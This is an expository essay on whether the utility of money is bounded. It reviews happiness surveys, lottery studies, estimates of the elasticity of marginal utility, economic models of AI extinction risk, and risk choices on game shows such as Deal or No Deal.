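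In 2024 Killingsworth compared the life satisfaction of the millionaires and the people on the Forbes list with that of his own participants, using the same scale. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 out of 7 and the wealthiest groups close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle and low incomes. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that even people earning over $500,000 a year were significantly less happy than the millionaires and billionaires. Killingsworth took this as evidence that happiness keeps rising with money even at high levels of wealth.

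Differences between the surveys probably account for part of the jump from Killingsworth's high earners to Donnelly and colleagues' millionaires. More than a third of the millionaires in their first survey had a personal income below $50,000, and the least wealthy, with fortunes of $1.5 to $2.9 million, already scored 5.79. It would be strange if a fortune of that size lifted people well above those who earn half a million a year, while another $13 million made almost no difference. Killingsworth's participants had a median age of 33, all lived in the United States, and moved a slider between "Not at all" and "Extremely". The millionaires were mostly middle-aged, came from many countries, and stated how far they agreed that they were satisfied. The Forbes list comparison is safer in this respect, because Diener and colleagues sent both groups the same questions.

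### What happens when people win money

All these studies compare different people, and happiness may lead to wealth as well as wealth to happiness. Donnelly and colleagues mention evidence that happier people are more likely to finish college and to get promoted. Lotteries help separate the two effects, because chance decides which players become rich.

The early lottery studies were small. Donnelly and colleagues describe a 1978 study of 22 people who had won about $480,000 on average. The winners were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in everyday activities. In a 2007 study, 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average were under more mental stress in the year they won, but slightly better off psychologically two years later.

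Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners with similar players who had won less or nothing. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. So money seems to cause at least some of the difference in life satisfaction between rich and poor, and it improves people's judgement of their lives more than their mood, much as Kahneman and Deaton found.

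A rough comparison suggests that the causal effect of money on happiness is not very different in size from the happiness gaps between richer and poorer households. In Stockholm University's *Winning the lottery*, an interview about the study, the researcher estimates that an unmarried person would have to win "several millions" to become as happy as a married one. If these are Swedish kronor, three million spread over twenty years is 150,000 a year, which would raise an annual income of 300,000 kronor by half. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, being married is associated with about a third of the gain in life evaluation associated with a fourfold income, which is about the gain associated with a 55% higher income. The match between the two figures is weak evidence, because they come from different countries and the interview's is only a ballpark.

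Lottery studies provide good evidence that extra money still helps people in a rich country, but hardly any evidence about whether the benefit has a ceiling, because the prizes were far smaller than the fortunes on the Forbes list.

### Why a straight line does not settle the question

Reported happiness cannot follow Killingsworth's straight line forever, because the logarithm of income has no upper limit and every happiness scale has one. Suppose people with incomes of $100,000 a year give an average score of 7 out of 10, and the average rises by 0.3 with each doubling of income. It then reaches 10 after ten doublings, at about $100 million, and can rise no further. The underlying feeling may or may not flatten too, so the line does not show that experienced utility is unbounded.

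In a 2007 Gallup poll that Stevenson and Wolfers analyse, all eight respondents with incomes above $500,000 chose the highest available answers, "very happy" and "very satisfied". If their incomes had doubled, the poll could not have registered any improvement. Diener and colleagues asked people what share of the time they were happy, and that measure also has a maximum, 100%.

A curve that never reaches the top of the scale can also look almost exactly like a straight line over the incomes for which there are good data. One example is

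score = 10·y/(3 + y), where y = 7·(x/100,000)^0.206

and x is income in dollars. The table compares it with the line that rises by 0.3 per doubling.

| Income | Straight line in log income | Bounded curve |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 6.00 | 5.92 |
| $100,000 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| $500,000 | 7.70 | 7.65 |
| $100 million | 9.99 | 9.06 |
| $1 billion | 10.99 | 9.40 |

Between $10,000 and $500,000 the two never differ by more than 0.08 points, a gap that would be hard to detect with only a few hundred people at the top of the range. They diverge substantially only at incomes that hardly anyone has, so happiness surveys have the same identification problem as choices between gambles.

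In Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), Killingsworth described the data as pretty good up to around $500,000 a year and said he strongly suspected that happiness would keep rising for a while beyond that. Some popular accounts extrapolate much further. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why income inequality in America is hurting collective happiness* reports a prediction that the same money would add 100 times as much happiness if it went to people earning $40,000 rather than $4 million. That ratio is correct if happiness rises with the logarithm of income, but $4 million is about eight times the income at which the data become sparse.

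The ways money makes people happier give some reason to expect the line to flatten eventually. In Killingsworth's 2021 data, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness, and a person who already decides how to spend every hour has little more control to gain. Free time is also limited. Knowledge at Wharton's *More money makes people happier but not at work* describes a 2025 study of nearly 30,000 employed Americans, in which Killingsworth found that happiness rose steadily with income outside working hours but not during them. For most people, happiness at work was flat or slightly lower at higher pay, although the 3% with incomes between $200,000 and $600,000 were the happiest at work. If extra money mostly improves free time, its effect on a person's day depends on how many free hours they have, and high earners tend to work longer.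 These reasons apply only to experienced utility, so they don't settle whether decision utility is bounded.

### Are the steps on a happiness scale equal?

Happiness ratings are ordinal, meaning that they put feelings in order but don't show how much better an 8 feels than a 7. Averages and slopes nevertheless treat the step from 6 to 7 as the same size as the step from 8 to 9. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts how doubts about measuring feelings led economists to base utility on preferences instead. For decades, economists largely gave up on comparing people's happiness.

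Two groups of people could give exactly the same answers even if happiness has a ceiling in one group and not in the other, because a point on the scale may represent different amounts of happiness. Consider the imaginary people whose score rises by 0.3 with each doubling of income, and suppose the scale has no top. If each extra point means that they feel twice as good, their happiness is proportional to income raised to the power 0.3, which has no limit. If each extra point instead closes half of the remaining distance to the best possible feeling, their happiness approaches a maximum and never passes it.

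Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, go further, arguing that ordinal answers often cannot even show which of two groups is happier on average. If one group's answers are more spread out, stretching the top of the scale favors the group with more very happy people, and stretching the bottom counts against the group with more very miserable people, so the ranking can flip. Standard statistical models avoid this only if happiness is equally spread out in both groups. In the nine prominent areas of happiness research that Bond and Lang examined, the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions. One finding that depends on them is the Easterlin paradox, the claim that people do not become happier as their country grows richer.

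This objection weakens claims about a plateau less than claims about a ceiling. If people with $100,000 and people with $400,000 gave the same spread of answers, stretching the scale would change both groups' scores in the same way, and the plateau would remain. If the richer group scores higher at every rank of the happiness distribution, no stretching can put the poorer group ahead. Killingsworth and colleagues' reanalysis comes close to meeting this second condition. Happiness rose with income at every rank they report, although above $100,000 the rise among the least happy was too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence against a general plateau therefore depends little on the distances between points on the happiness scale, but the straightness of the line and any conclusion about a ceiling do depend on them.

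This defence assumes that rich and poor people use the scale in the same way. If billionaires compare their lives with those of other billionaires, a billionaire's 7 may mean a better life than a nurse's 7. Reported happiness would then level off as income rose, even though well-being kept increasing.

Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that even the claim of diminishing returns depends on an assumption about how survey answers translate into well-being. They found this more troubling in theory than in practice, because other standard ways of scoring the answers gave national averages that correlated with theirs at more than 0.99. This is reassuring evidence about which countries are happier, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because the alternatives they tried are among the models that Bond and Lang criticize, and a curve could still bend at the top despite such a high correlation.

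The economists Jeffrey Bloem and Andrew Oswald propose a test that uses only whether each answer lies above or below the median, so the spacing of the scale no longer matters. With this test they reproduce some of the main earlier findings, including ones on the effect of higher income. But because the test discards the distances between answers, it cannot show how quickly well-being rises among the rich, which is needed to determine whether there is a ceiling.

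## Does the falling marginal utility of consumption imply a bound?

Most published estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility, η, are above 1, so a 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by more than 1%. If η stayed above 1 by a fixed margin at every level of consumption, utility would have a ceiling.

### The threshold at one

The usual assumption is that η is the same at every level of consumption. Marginal utility is then c^(−η), where c is consumption, and adding it up gives the utility function

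u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or log c if η = 1.

When η is below 1, the exponent is positive and utility grows without limit. An η of one half, for instance, gives a square root. When η is above 1, the exponent is negative, so c^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. With η = 2, utility is −1/c, which rises towards zero and never reaches it. (The ceiling is at zero only because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary.)

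The threshold is at η = 1 because each doubling of consumption adds 2^(1−η) times as much utility as the doubling before it. At η = 1, every doubling adds the same amount, so enough of them will raise utility above any bound. At η = 1.5, each adds only 71% as much as the last, so all future doublings together add 3.4 times as much utility as the next one alone.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on how far η is above 1. Suppose a person's consumption could either rise from c to infinity or fall to a fraction k of c. The gain is c^(1−η)/(η−1), and the loss is (k^(1−η) − 1) times as much. The two are equal when k^(1−η) = 2, so

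k = 2^(−1/(η−1)).

If the same function also describes choices under risk, the person is indifferent between keeping their present consumption and taking a coin flip between a fraction k of it and infinite consumption. The table applies this to someone who spends $50,000 a year, with the result of the flip lasting for life. The last column shows how much they would have to spend each year to get 90% of the way from their present utility to the ceiling.

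| η | k | Yearly consumption on tails | 90% of the way to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | $12,500 | $5 million |
| 1.4 | 0.18 | $8,800 | $16 million |
| 1.3 | 0.10 | $5,000 | $108 million |
| 1.2 | 0.03 | $1,600 | $5 billion |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | $49 | $500 trillion |

Someone with η = 2 would refuse a coin flip that risked leaving them with $24,000 a year, however large the prize. Plenty of people would take that bet, but probably far fewer would risk living on $5,000 a year in a rich country. So values of η around 1.3 to 1.5 imply ceilings that are at least believable, unlike the laboratory curve on which $77 for sure beats an even chance of unlimited money. At η = 1.1 utility still has a ceiling, but the person would stake everything above $49 a year on a coin flip if the prize were large enough. For any sum that exists, they would behave much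 like someone whose utility is unbounded.

### How economists estimate η

The economists Daniel Acland and David Greenberg pooled 1,711 American and British estimates of η from 158 studies. The average was 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05. The studies used several quite different methods.

One method uses happiness surveys. If each doubling of income raises happiness by less than the doubling before, η is above 1. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) analysed six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Its estimates of η ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26. This method assumes that each step on the happiness scale represents the same amount of utility. Layard and colleagues tested whether steps near the top represent more and found a small bias. Correcting for it lowered the estimate to 1.24.

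Other happiness data imply that η is at or below the threshold. Killingsworth found that average happiness rises linearly with the logarithm of income, which makes η exactly 1. Stevenson and Wolfers found that, in most of the countries they examined, life evaluation rises more steeply with the logarithm of income at higher incomes, which makes η less than 1.

Most of the pooled estimates come from how people's saving responds to interest rates. When rates rise, people can consume more later for each dollar they save now. Those whose marginal utility falls steeply respond little, because the later dollars would be worth much less to them. In the standard model, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate speeds up the yearly growth of a person's consumption by 1/η points, so a response of half a point means η is 2. The model assumes that people plan rationally, can borrow freely, and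 enjoy each year's consumption independently of other years'.

The estimates from the saving studies average about 1.7, but they vary widely. Of the individual estimates, 14% are negative, which would mean that marginal utility rises with consumption, and 26% are above 5. More than half are not statistically significant.

Demand for food provides another estimate. Suppose people buy 0.5% more food when their income rises by 1%, and 0.4% more when food becomes 1% cheaper. The rise in income has the same effect as a price cut of about 1.25%, which suggests that a dollar has lost about 1.25% of its value to them. (The full formula includes a small correction for the share of income spent on food.) This method works only if people's enjoyment of food does not depend on what else they consume. The average estimate from studies of demand is a 1.2% loss in value for each 1% rise in income.

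Tax schedules give an estimate if one assumes that lawmakers want every taxpayer to sacrifice the same amount of utility. In that case

η = log(1 − marginal tax rate)/log(1 − average tax rate).

If someone pays 20% of their income in tax, and 30% on the last dollar, the method gives an η of 1.6. But a flat tax always gives 1, and any tax whose marginal rate is above its average rate gives more than 1. The method therefore implies a ceiling on utility wherever income tax is progressive, even if lawmakers made it progressive to win votes or because they care most about the poor.

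Labour supply has the same threshold. A raise makes each hour of work pay more, but it also makes each dollar worth less to the worker. If people live entirely on their wages, and their enjoyment of free time does not depend on what they spend, these effects cancel at η = 1, and a permanent raise leaves their hours unchanged. If η is higher, a raise leads them to work less. Working hours in rich countries have fallen since the nineteenth century while wages have risen many times over, which suggests an η somewhat above 1, although labour laws and taxes have also helped shorten the working week.

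Researchers also estimate η from insurance, because the amount people pay in premiums beyond what they expect to get back indicates how much they dislike risk. This gives η only if the same utility function describes both choices under risk and welfare. *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2019) combined British evidence from insurance, saving, demand and taxes. Its central estimate was 1.5, with a confidence interval that excluded 1, the value in official British guidance at the time.

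The last source of evidence is a 2018 survey of about 200 experts by the economist Moritz Drupp and colleagues. But experts can probably estimate η only from the studies above, or by working backwards from a discount rate that seems right, so their answers add little independent evidence.

Some evidence also points to a value of η well below 1. In a simple model, the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death is proportional to u(c)/u′(c), the utility of being alive divided by the marginal utility of money. When income rises by 1%, this amount rises by η per cent plus the percentage rise in utility, so it must rise by more than η per cent. Acland and Greenberg cite an average rise of only about 0.6%. Taken at face value, this puts η below 0.6 and means that utility has no ceiling. They set this evidence aside because the model leaves out too much of what people feel about death.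 This objection is reasonable, but the models of saving and taxation are hardly more realistic.

### The official figure of 1.4

The US Office of Management and Budget briefly set η at 1.4 in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, so that agencies could give more weight to costs and benefits for poorer people. If the median household income is $75,000, a dollar counts 4.7 times as much for a household with $25,000 as for the median household, and about a tenth as much for one with $400,000. The office drew on six kinds of evidence but left out Acland and Greenberg's average because their data included 75 duplicate estimates.

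That guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which does not endorse such weights (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also revoked a companion circular that used the same value of 1.4.

To weigh a poor household's dollar against a rich one's, an agency only needs to know how marginal utility differs between the incomes that households have. The figure of 1.4 was meant for that comparison, not to describe utility at enormous levels of wealth.

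### Why an estimate above one is not enough

Between $10,000 and $1 million a year, marginal utility falls by a factor of 79 for a person with η = 0.95 and 126 for a person with η = 1.05. Only the second person's utility has an upper bound, but none of the methods is precise enough to tell the two people apart reliably.

The pooled average is 1.61, but some groups of studies average closer to 1. American studies average 1.7 and British ones 1.3, while older studies average 1.9 and those since 2000 only 1.1. Acland and Greenberg found that none of the differences between methods, countries or periods was statistically significant when they considered them together. But only seven of the studies used a method other than saving or demand, so they could easily have missed a real difference between methods. Even if the average η is 1.61, many people could have an η below 1.

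A larger problem is that η may change with consumption. If a person's η were 1.5 up to $10 million a year and 0.9 above that, their utility would be unbounded, even though every estimate from ordinary incomes would put η well above the threshold. Utility could also be bounded despite low estimates, if η were 0.9 among ordinary people and 1.5 among billionaires. Economists assume a constant η largely because it is convenient. In 1986 George Szpiro tested the assumption on insurance data and could not reject it, but such data reflect ordinary wealth. At η = 1.26, the value from the happiness surveys, someone who now spends $50,000 a year would have to spend about $350 million a year to get 90% of the way to the ceiling.

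One reason to expect η to fall at high levels of wealth is that rich people can give money away. Suppose a woman who spends $50,000 a year on herself has an η of 1.5 for her own consumption, and values a dollar given to a needy stranger a thousandth as much as her own last dollar. If her spending on herself rises to $5 million a year, her last dollar is worth a thousandth of what it was worth at $50,000. She would then rather give away each further dollar, and her decision utility rises linearly with money for as long as there are strangers in equal need.

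### Can anyone measure how fast marginal utility falls?

A more basic objection is that better data would not help. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, uses utility to mean wellbeing. He argues that there is no objective way to tell whether a person's marginal utility falls with income, let alone how fast, because choices show what people prefer but not by how much.

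Suppose a man finds a coin flip between $25,000 and $100,000 a year exactly as good as $50,000 for certain. This fits logarithmic utility, and people usually conclude that going from $25,000 to $50,000 improves his life as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. But he would make the same choices if his wellbeing were proportional to his income, so that the second step was twice as valuable, and he simply disliked risk.

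More generally, if a person ranks gambles by expected utility, any increasing function f of expected utility gives the same ranking. Their wellbeing from a sure income could therefore be f(u) for any such f. If u is log c, wellbeing could be proportional to c, which has no upper bound, or equal to −1/c, which stays below zero.

Hammitt finds the same gap in the other methods. People who spread their spending evenly over time may just like a steady standard of living. Using happiness surveys requires assuming that the steps on the scale are equal in size and the same for everyone. Tax rates may reflect a special concern for the badly off, as well as the need to preserve incentives to work. He concludes that officials who want to weigh a poor person's dollar against a rich person's have to rely on judgement.

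One reply, which Hammitt attributes to the philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler, is to assume that people are risk-neutral about wellbeing. The choices that the man with the coin flip makes between gambles would then measure his wellbeing. But this assumption rules out aversion to risk in wellbeing, which Beckstead and Thomas call pure risk aversion, and it is far from obvious that nobody has it.

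Another reply is to ask people directly which of two improvements is greater, such as a raise from $20,000 to $30,000 or one from $100,000 to $110,000. Sufficiently consistent answers determine a scale on which differences are meaningful. Hammitt accepts the mathematics but points out that no choice can reveal such a comparison, because nobody can start from both incomes at once. The comparison therefore depends on the person's own judgement.

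Acland and Greenberg take the more practical approach of accepting the standard models, as economists do in most other work, and checking whether different methods give similar values. Rough agreement between happiness surveys, saving and food purchases would be a surprising coincidence if the methods had nothing in common. But the agreement is only rough, and the estimates range down to the threshold.

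Hammitt's argument applies to wellbeing but not to decision utility, because choices between gambles do determine decision utility. But estimates from happiness, saving, food and taxes are evidence about decision utility only if the function they measure also governs choices under risk. The remaining estimates come from insurance, which protects people against losses, so they provide little evidence about how people value enormous gains.

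### Health spending and the risk of extinction

Some economists have taken an η above 1 as given and worked out what follows. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, used it to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their resources on health, from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In their basic model, lifetime utility is the number of years a person can expect to live times the utility of each year,

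u(c) = b + c^(1−η)/(1−η).

With η above 1, a year's utility never exceeds b, however much the person consumes, but each extra year of life adds as much as the one before. As people get richer, they therefore gain more from buying extra years of life than from buying a third car. In most of Hall and Jones's projections, the optimal share of spending on health rises above 30% by the middle of this century.

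Hall and Jones point out that this explanation doesn't require utility to have a ceiling. Extending life by 1% always adds 1% to lifetime utility, while 1% more consumption adds a shrinking percentage as people get richer. This is also true of logarithmic utility with a positive constant added, which is unbounded. In *Life and Growth*, Jones found that safety eventually takes priority over economic growth for many utility functions, including the logarithm. So a rising share of spending on health fits both bounded and unbounded utility.

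The ceiling matters more when the possible gain in consumption is very large. Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth from AI. He set the utility of death at zero and assumed that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. He got this ratio by valuing the life of an American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and dividing by yearly consumption of about $40,000.

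In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Using AI is worthwhile until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk has reached one in three. With η = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all, even with logarithmic utility.

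In the second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the technology. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth instead of 2%, or for immediate infinite consumption. The figures for η = 1.01, 2 and 3 are Jones's. Those for η = 1.26 (the estimate from happiness surveys) and η = 1.61 (Acland and Greenberg's estimate) follow from his formula.

| η | For 10% growth | For infinite consumption |
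|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.26 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.61 | 8% | 13% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At η = 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. But at η = 1.01, where utility is bounded, a 93% risk is still worth taking, which is hardly more appealing. A bound leads to caution only if people's utility is already fairly close to it. Jones emphasizes η values of 2 and above, which make the case for caution look stronger than most direct estimates of η would.

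The ceiling also applies only to the utility of a single year. If AI halved death rates as well, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise to 29% at η = 2 and 26.5% at η = 3, because living longer adds utility beyond the ceiling for any one year.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much smaller acceptable risks. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction at η = 1, but only 0.28% at η = 1.5 (their text misprints this as 0.0028%) and about 0.001% at η = 2. The gap arises mainly because of where they set the zero point of utility. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be just worth living. At η = 1.5 this makes a year of life worth some 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. People are then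 so close to the upper bound on utility that growth can add almost nothing to it. Growiec and Prettner also caution that they use one number for both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and that the same number may not fit both.

### Refusing any price for a high risk of death

The same reasoning suggests testing individuals by asking whether any amount of money would persuade them to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. If death has zero utility and money has unbounded utility, a large enough prize makes the game worthwhile. So someone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse every prize must have bounded utility for money.

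Under Jones's assumption about the value of a year of life, the highest risk of death that money could compensate for is 1/(1 + 6(η−1)). This is 14% at η = 2, so someone with that η would refuse the game however large the prize. It is 21% at η = 1.61 and 39% at η = 1.26, so people with either η would play if the prize were large enough.

Refusals to take very high risks of death for money prove little, because someone with logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, would refuse too. With the same value for a year of life, they would accept the one-in-six risk if it more than tripled their consumption. They would need about 400 times their present consumption to accept a 50% risk, and about 3 × 10²³ times to accept a 90% risk, which is far more than the world could ever pay them. Turning down all the money on Earth for a 90% risk is therefore no evidence of a ceiling, but turning it down for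 a one-in-six risk would be much stronger evidence, if people's stated refusals are sincere and based on the money.

It may not be. Wages for dangerous jobs show what people accept for a yearly risk of death of around one in 10,000, and nobody can run an experiment with a risk of one in six. People who say they would refuse may be thinking of children who depend on them, or may consider it wrong to sell their lives. Others might accept a high risk of death if the money went to their families, and for them dying with a large inheritance to leave has a different utility from dying without one.

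## How do people choose when very large sums are at stake?

To learn how people value large gains, researchers have to fund large prizes themselves or study choices where someone else funds them. Some have run experiments in countries where a few hundred dollars is several months' income, and others have studied television game shows with prizes of up to five million euros.

Most of these studies estimate relative risk aversion, which is the counterpart of η for decision utility and is defined over wealth instead of consumption. As with η, utility has a ceiling only if the value is above 1.

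### Raising the stakes in the laboratory

Around 1980, Hans Binswanger offered farmers in rural India gambles worth up to a month's income. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata later paid people in Beijing up to three months' wages. *Rationality on the rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010) reports that relative risk aversion rose significantly with the stakes in both experiments. But people in Beijing appeared to like risk when asked to sell a gamble, because they demanded a high price, and to dislike it when asked to buy one, because they offered a low price.

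Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, asked people to choose between two lotteries ten times, rather than to put a price on them. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both lotteries had a 10% chance of paying the higher amount, and this chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice, to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings picks the safe lottery four times and then switches. More risk-averse people switch later.

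All 212 participants made these choices for the small prizes, and most also made them for real prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large. At 90 times the original size, the risky lottery paid either $346.50 or $9. Participants had to give up their winnings from the small lotteries to play for the large prizes, and nobody declined.

With the small prizes, 66% of people made more than four safe choices, compared with 81% when the prizes were 20 times as large. The share whose choices implied relative risk aversion above 0.97 rose from 4% to 17%. When the large prizes were only hypothetical, people were about as cautious as they had been with the small ones. In a 2005 comment on *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues objected that people had always faced the small prizes first. Holt and Laury then collected new data without this order, and people still became more cautious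 as real prizes grew.

The curve that Holt and Laury fitted to their 2002 data is the expo-power function on which $77 for sure beats a coin flip for any prize. On this curve, relative risk aversion at a prize of y dollars is

r + α(1−r)·y^(1−r) = 0.269 + 0.0212·y^0.731.

The formula gives 0.33 at $3.85, 1 at about $127 and 1.8 at $346.50, the largest prize. It keeps rising after that and exceeds 500 at a million dollars, but the data support the rise only up to a few hundred dollars, and the higher values are extrapolated from the equation.

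### A game show that resembles an experiment

In the Dutch version of *Deal or No Deal*, 26 briefcases hold sums from one cent to €5 million. The contestant picks one as her own and leaves it closed. She then opens six of the others, which reveals six prizes she has not won. A banker then offers to buy her case for a sure sum. If she says "deal", she takes the money and the game ends. If she says "no deal", she opens five more cases and gets a new offer. She can get up to nine offers, the last when only two cases remain. Offers usually start below 10% of the average remaining prize and climb to around 100%.

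*Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2010) describes the ideal experiment on risk aversion as one in which people reveal their certainty equivalents for simple gambles over a wide range of prizes. The television game *Deal or No Deal* comes close. Contestants need no skill, can see the odds, and cannot bargain over offers. In the Italian version, a housekeeper whose box held either €1 or €100,000 turned down €33,000 and ended up with €1. Her refusal implies that the gamble was worth at least €33,000 to her.

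Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, analysed the choices of 151 contestants on the game show in three countries. Most were only moderately cautious. No German or American contestant accepted an offer of less than about half the average remaining prize. The Dutch contestants played for much more and stopped earlier. In the third round, when the average remaining prize was over €400,000, ten of the 51 Dutch contestants sold their case for 36% of that average.

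Post and colleagues fitted an expo-power function to contestants' choices in each country and estimated from the same data how much wealth contestants had in mind besides the prize. The last column of the table, derived from these estimates, shows the sure sum that someone with the fitted function would prefer to a coin flip between nothing and an unlimited prize.

| Country | Average prize | Largest prize | α | r | Fitted wealth | Sure sum that beats any coin flip |
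|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €25,000 | €250,000 | 0.0000158 | 0 | €544 | €44,000 |
| United States | €105,000 | €800,000 | 0.0000418 | 0.171 | €101,898 | €157,000 |
| Netherlands | €400,000 | €5 million | 0.424 | 0.791 | €75,203 | €75,000 |

All three curves have a ceiling, but the sure sums are hundreds or thousands of times the $77 from the laboratory. If contestants had followed Holt and Laury's curve, they would generally have taken the banker's first offer, but none did.

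### A ceiling that moves with the prizes

Post and colleagues also had students in Rotterdam play the game for real money, in the same scenarios as on Dutch television. The average prize was about €40 in one experiment and about €400 in another. The students came from the same population, so one utility function for money should describe both groups. On the curve fitted to the smaller game, €36 for sure is better than a coin flip between nothing and any prize, however large, and €400 has more than 99.9% of the utility of an unlimited prize. Students in the larger game should therefore have taken almost any decent early offer.

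Students in the larger game played almost exactly like those in the smaller one. Both groups stopped in round 6.9 on average, and the best offers they refused averaged 82% of the average remaining prize. The utility curve had to be stretched about tenfold to fit the larger game, which raised the sure sum that beats any coin flip to about €370. The students' choices depended on how a sum compared with the other prizes in their game, and the fitted ceiling moved with those prizes. This is strong evidence that such a ceiling is not a limit on what money is worth to a person.

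Contestants' choices also depended on their earlier luck. Post and colleagues classed contestants as losers if the cases they had opened left them with unusually poor prospects, and as winners if their prospects were unusually good. In the Netherlands, losers accepted 14% of offers and winners 25%, compared with 31% for everyone else. The three groups ranked in the same order in Germany and the United States.

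One of the losers was Frank, who turned down €75,000 when his five remaining prizes included €500,000. He then opened the case with the €500,000, and the average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He refused €2,400 and then €3,500. At the end he refused €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. Susanne, a German contestant, was hesitant in the early rounds but kept opening cases with small prizes. With only €100,000 and €150,000 left, she turned down €125,000 and won €150,000.

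Frank would probably not have taken such a bad bet if he had started the evening with €6,000. Post and colleagues suggest that people judge a prize against what they had come to expect, and adjust their expectations slowly, so €10,000 looks small to someone who had hoped for half a million. A model built on this idea correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for the expo-power function. The winners' boldness is also hard to explain if utility has a nearby ceiling, because they had the most money at stake and should then have been the most cautious.

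### An average on the border

The Italian show has 20 boxes and prizes of up to €500,000. Bombardini and Trebbi studied 252 episodes and assumed that relative risk aversion varies between people but does not change with a person's wealth. They found an average of 0.88 if contestants compare each offer only with the remaining prizes, and 1.19 if they also think ahead to later offers. The average is 1.37 if contestants also try to learn from the offers what is in their box, which the banker knows.

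These averages lie on both sides of 1, the border between bounded and unbounded utility. People also differed widely, with standard deviations of 0.53, 1.05 and 1.28 in the three models. Under the bell curve that Bombardini and Trebbi assume, 41%, 57% or 61% of contestants had a relative risk aversion above 1, depending on the model. So even if each contestant's relative risk aversion were constant, some would have bounded utility and others would not.

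When no remaining prize was above €25,000, contestants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who care only about average winnings. Logarithmic utility predicts nearly the same behavior, since a few thousand euros changes most people's wealth by a small percentage. Bombardini and Trebbi therefore think that a single utility curve can explain one person's choices over both small and large sums, which Rabin's theorem had seemed to rule out. They found that few contestants made choices that contradicted each other. Their model gives each person a separate curve, so differences between the curves can account for some of the variation that Post and colleagues attribute to luck.

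The estimates also depend on what counts as wealth. The figures above assume that contestants added the prize to one year's income, about €18,000 on average. If they instead considered the prize alone, the average falls to about 0.5, and if they added it to ten years' income, it rises to about 3. These three assumptions give similar values to a coin flip between nothing and €100,000:

| Wealth | Relative risk aversion | Value of the coin flip | Ceiling |
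|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | €25,000 | no |
| €18,000 | 1 | €28,000 | no |
| €180,000 | 3 | €34,000 | yes |

On the last curve, €75,000 for sure is better than a coin flip for a prize of any size, while on the other two the coin flip is better if the prize is large enough. Nobody knows what level of wealth contestants had in mind, so the same choices can suggest that utility has a ceiling or that it has none. An earlier version of the paper *Deal or No Deal?*, based on 53 Australian and Dutch episodes, estimated average relative risk aversion at roughly 1 to 2 for wealth between zero and 50,000.

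The estimates also depend on how far ahead contestants are assumed to look. When Bombardini and Trebbi applied their method to Dutch episodes, they got 0.38 if contestants are assumed to ignore later offers and 2.00 if they are assumed to anticipate them. Post and colleagues report that another team found that an exponential utility function, which has a ceiling, fitted Italian contestants' choices significantly better than one with constant relative risk aversion.

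### Why other shows give other answers

Estimates from other game shows vary much more. Bombardini and Trebbi cite a figure of 4.8 for *Card Sharks*, where contestants bet on whether the next playing card will be higher or lower, and figures well above 3 for *Lingo*, where they draw balls from an urn. The economist Andrew Metrick could not reject the hypothesis that contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* care only about average winnings.

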